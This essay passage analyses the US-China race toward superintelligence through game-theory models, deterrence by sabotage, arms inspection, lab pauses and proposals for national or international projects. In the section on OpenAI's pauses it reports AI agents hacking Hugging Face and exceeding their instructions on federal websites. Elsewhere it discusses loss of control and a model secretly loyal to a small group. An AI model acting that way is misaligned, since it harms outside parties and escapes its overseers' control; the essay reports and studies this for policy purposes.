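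Below that cost, each state does better to race whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Above that cost, a state does better to pause if it expects the other to pause, but it will still race if it expects the other to race, because pausing would leave it with the same risk of disaster and no chance of winning. This is a trust dilemma. If the loser gets half the prize instead of nothing, the cost at which pausing becomes worthwhile falls from 2.3 to about 0.7, so an offer to share the benefits of AI could make restraint easier.

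The full model allows one state to be ahead. When the two are nearly level, both race unless they expect a disaster to be very harmful. When one is far ahead and fears losing control, it may pause on its own because it expects to win anyway, while the other keeps racing in the hope of overtaking it. A merger that lengthened the American lead could therefore make it reasonable for the United States, but not China, to slow down.

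In both versions, states act on how much harm their leaders believe a disaster would do. Roussel and colleagues think this perceived harm is rising, and cite surveys in which 64 per cent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe. The president's opinion probably matters more than a survey, and Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that Trump believes fears about AI are overblown.

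### The Manhattan Trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions usually used to justify an American superintelligence project also imply that racing would be disastrous. Those assumptions are that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care most about survival.

If both assumptions are true, the project could start a war. An advantage over a nuclear power is decisive only if it removes the threat of nuclear retaliation. If the Chinese government saw such a system coming, it would have reason to attack American data centres before the system was ready, perhaps with hackers or conventional missiles. If Chinese spies could steal the work, China would not need to attack, but the project would also have gained no lead. Tighter security might prevent theft, but it would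 put more of the project in one place, where a single strike could destroy it.

Katzke and Futerman consider three ways around this. China might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then the United States would have no race to win. The United States might hide its progress, but this would be hard for a project with enormous data centres. Or China might hold back because it expected to win, but then the race would be so close that neither country could spare time for safety. They also quote Amodei of Anthropic, who hoped that democracies could use AI to bring about an "eternal 1991". This is unlikely to reassure Chinese leaders, who remember that the Soviet Communist Party lost power that year.

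Winning the race would bring other dangers. A system able to defeat every army could also defeat the state that built it. It would give that state a decisive advantage only if it improved too quickly for rivals to catch up, and that speed would leave its builders little time to learn how to control it. If they did control it, a few officials or executives could use it to overthrow their own country's institutions.

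Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state that thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p* can expect 10*p* from holding back and 1 + *p* from racing, so it should hold back if *p* is more than one ninth. Inspection would not have to be very reliable to give it that much confidence. But this threshold depends heavily on the payoff for mutual restraint. If that payoff were 3 instead of 10, *p* would have to be more than one half.

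The argument works well against people who believe in both the military advantage and the danger of losing control, but a government may believe in only one. If its leaders believe in the advantage but dismiss the danger, they will see much less value in restraint. If they expect AI to spread gradually through the economy, as electricity did, they have no reason to race for superintelligence or to bomb anyone else's project, though they might still compete hard for customers.

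Even leaders who see the danger may race if they distrust their rival. In another of the paper's examples, American leaders see a 10 per cent chance of losing control if they build superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if they do not. If they think a Chinese superintelligence would be as bad as losing control, they will build their own. Competition compels them as it did Birch's owner, although he could see his rival's machine and they have to guess what China will do.

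### Sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang say the threat of attack could keep the peace, through what they call mutual assured AI malfunction. Each great power would sabotage any rival project that seemed likely to give its owner dominance, starting with espionage and hacking and going as far as bombing data centres. Since every government would expect this, none would attempt such a project.

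A merged national project would be the most obvious target, so the threat of sabotage might deter the United States from creating one or from using it to seek dominance. But deterrence works only if each side can tell when the other has gone too far, and a lab can greatly improve a model with new software that satellites can't detect. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the dangers of advanced AI, argued in 2025 that the plan needed changes before it would meet the conditions for deterrence. Sabotage could also lead to the war it was meant to prevent, especially since the United States and China already have a dangerous dispute over Taiwan. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) concludes that an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to become a war.

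### Agreements and inspection

National control might make it easier to reach an agreement with China. A government that ran the only American project would know what its researchers were training and could stop them without passing a law or fighting a company in court. Foreign inspectors would have fewer organisations to watch. Katzke and Futerman think inspection could work with or without national control, because superintelligence would probably require data centres large enough for satellites to find. Auditors, whistleblowers and monitoring devices built into chips could provide further evidence. Inspection would become harder if labs learned to train superintelligence with fewer chips or to spread the work across many small sites.

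Katzke and Futerman cite the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who found that arms agreements are rare mainly because inspections thorough enough to catch cheating often reveal military secrets too. The problem is smallest when inspectors can easily tell the forbidden technology from civilian technology, and when neither the military nor the economy depends on the forbidden technology yet. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence will meet both conditions until somebody builds it, though AI in general does not. They suggest training the largest models on separate computers from those that run military AI.

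A project under the security agencies would probably mix the two, so nationalisation could make an agreement easier to sign but harder to verify. In the 2013 model, inspections might also make the race more dangerous if they revealed that it was very close. Ideally, inspectors could check that a rival was obeying the agreement without learning how capable that rival was.

The US and Chinese governments have already made some agreements without nationalising their labs. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). A dialogue planned for November in Shenzhen was to cover shared testing methods and direct alerts about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi Jinping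 then agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI.

These agreements do not limit how fast either country develops AI. AsiaOne quotes Bessent as saying that the agreement on military decisions had "nothing to do with competition", and he added that American labs had to keep their lead. Like Cold War missile treaties, the agreements leave both countries free to compete in any area not covered.

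### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI stopped some of its most important work twice in 2026, which suggests that competition leaves AI labs some choice about whether to stop alone.

The first pause followed the July hack of the AI start-up Hugging Face by an OpenAI model. On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had halted reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. The company reported great cost and delays to its research. Its new monitoring also needed about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitored.

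In late September OpenAI stopped training its latest models again. Condon reports that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal websites, in one case by posting public information from the financial regulator elsewhere on the internet. Days later the company delayed a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, which OpenAI had to balance against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI says the pause ended on 1 October. In December the company was still one of the leading labs.

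This is good evidence against strict compulsion, since a lab in a close race gave up time and money without losing its place. But both pauses were shorter than the one month of slack the American leader had before the merger in the invented example. OpenAI also had commercial reasons to stop, because a company whose models break into other people's computers may lose customers and invite regulation.

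OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not want to slow down alone for long. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that in September he talked to his staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival labs, though the labs might find it hard to agree. The head of Anthropic also called for a slowdown. Like the Staffordshire potters, both executives could more easily accept a restriction that also bound their competitors.

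The government could have imposed a pause, but it was less willing to slow down than the companies were. In the same week as OpenAI's second pause, Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was far ahead of China and intended to stay there. In the mathematical models, a long lead allows the leader to be careful, but Trump used the American lead as a reason to keep going. If his administration had been running OpenAI that week, it might not have allowed the pause.

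### What China is racing for

The pressure on an American project also depends on what its rivals are trying to build. Chinese policy mainly emphasizes using AI throughout the economy. The "AI Plus" plan, which China's cabinet published in August 2025, sets targets for how widely people and businesses should use AI by 2027 and 2030, but none for building AGI. In *The most dangerous fiction* (2026), the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that American talk of a race to superintelligence goes well beyond the evidence about Chinese aims.

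Some Chinese companies have larger ambitions. According to Roussel and colleagues, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a plan to develop superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. The government could also change its mind. The chips and engineers it needs to put AI into factories would be useful for a military project, much as the Stalingrad tractor works was for making tanks.

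But if Chinese leaders mainly want economic growth, an American crash programme would be racing against a Chinese project that does not yet exist, and might persuade them to start one. Hadshar and Davidson's best guess is that merging Western AI projects would have this effect and intensify racing between the two countries.

### How far the Soviet comparison holds

Like the Soviet economy, a merged American project would face a dangerous competitor abroad but none at home. The two are otherwise quite different.

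| | Soviet Union in the Cold War | A merged American AI project |
|---|---|---|
| Main rivals | A much richer country and its allies, and later China | Chinese labs, a few months behind on public tests |
| Commercial pressure | The trade monopoly kept foreign goods out | Customers could switch to Chinese models |
| Copying | A stolen design still needed factories | A stolen model needs only chips to run it |
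| Secrecy | The state hid most military spending | Outsiders can see data centres but not better software |
| Verification | Satellites could count missile silos | Inspectors must find out what the chips are computing |

The most important difference from the Soviet case is that the United States would be ahead. Cliff's argument works best for a country that has to match the weapons of a more productive rival, and China is closer to that position today. A leading country with more chips than its rival should have more freedom to slow down than Soviet planners had.

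But a lead in AI is easier to lose than a lead in nuclear weapons was. Soviet spies learned some of the Manhattan Project's main secrets, but the Soviet Union could not test a bomb until 1949 because it first had to build plants to produce the fissile material. Anyone who stole an AI model could use it immediately if they had enough chips, so a single national project would have to worry even about rivals that seemed far behind.

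The managers of a national AI project would also find out much sooner than Soviet planners did if they were falling behind. People compare AI models within days of their release, so a project that served the public would come under pressure from a better foreign model nearly as quickly as a private firm would. A project that worked only for the military would not lose customers, but its managers would have to guess how strong their rivals were, as Soviet planners did.

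### One project for the world

An international project would have nobody left to race if every country able to build advanced AI joined it and none cheated. Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed such a body, the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), in 2023. It would be the only organisation in the world allowed to develop the most advanced AI. Its member states would enforce a ban on development elsewhere and share the benefits.

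Bukharin's objections to a cartel of great powers apply to this plan. The United States leads in both chips and models, so it might refuse to join or demand a larger share than China would accept. Members could also run secret projects at home with researchers who had learned the methods at the international one.

If the plan worked, the project would have the unchecked power that Bukharin saw in a single world trust. Forethought tentatively opposes even a single Western project for this reason. With no competitors, few outsiders would have the skill to notice if a small group had trained a model to be secretly loyal to them. The project would also have no commercial reason to sell its best systems, so everyone else would have less access to them. The founders could write rules against these abuses, but they would be relying on an extremely powerful organisation to keep obeying them. A world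 project would also lack the foreign rivals that could expose or resist a Western one.

Hadshar and Davidson suggest ways to centralise only part of the work. A central project could do the basic training and safety tests, then give several companies access to models nearly as good as its best, which they would adapt and sell. Alternatively, labs could stay separate but would need a central body's approval before training a much more capable model. Governments could extend this approval system across borders by agreeing on a common limit and inspecting each other's data centres. This would leave more pressure to race than a world project would, because any country could withdraw. But each country would keep experts who could recognise abuses in the others' projects, and customers would still have more than one supplier.
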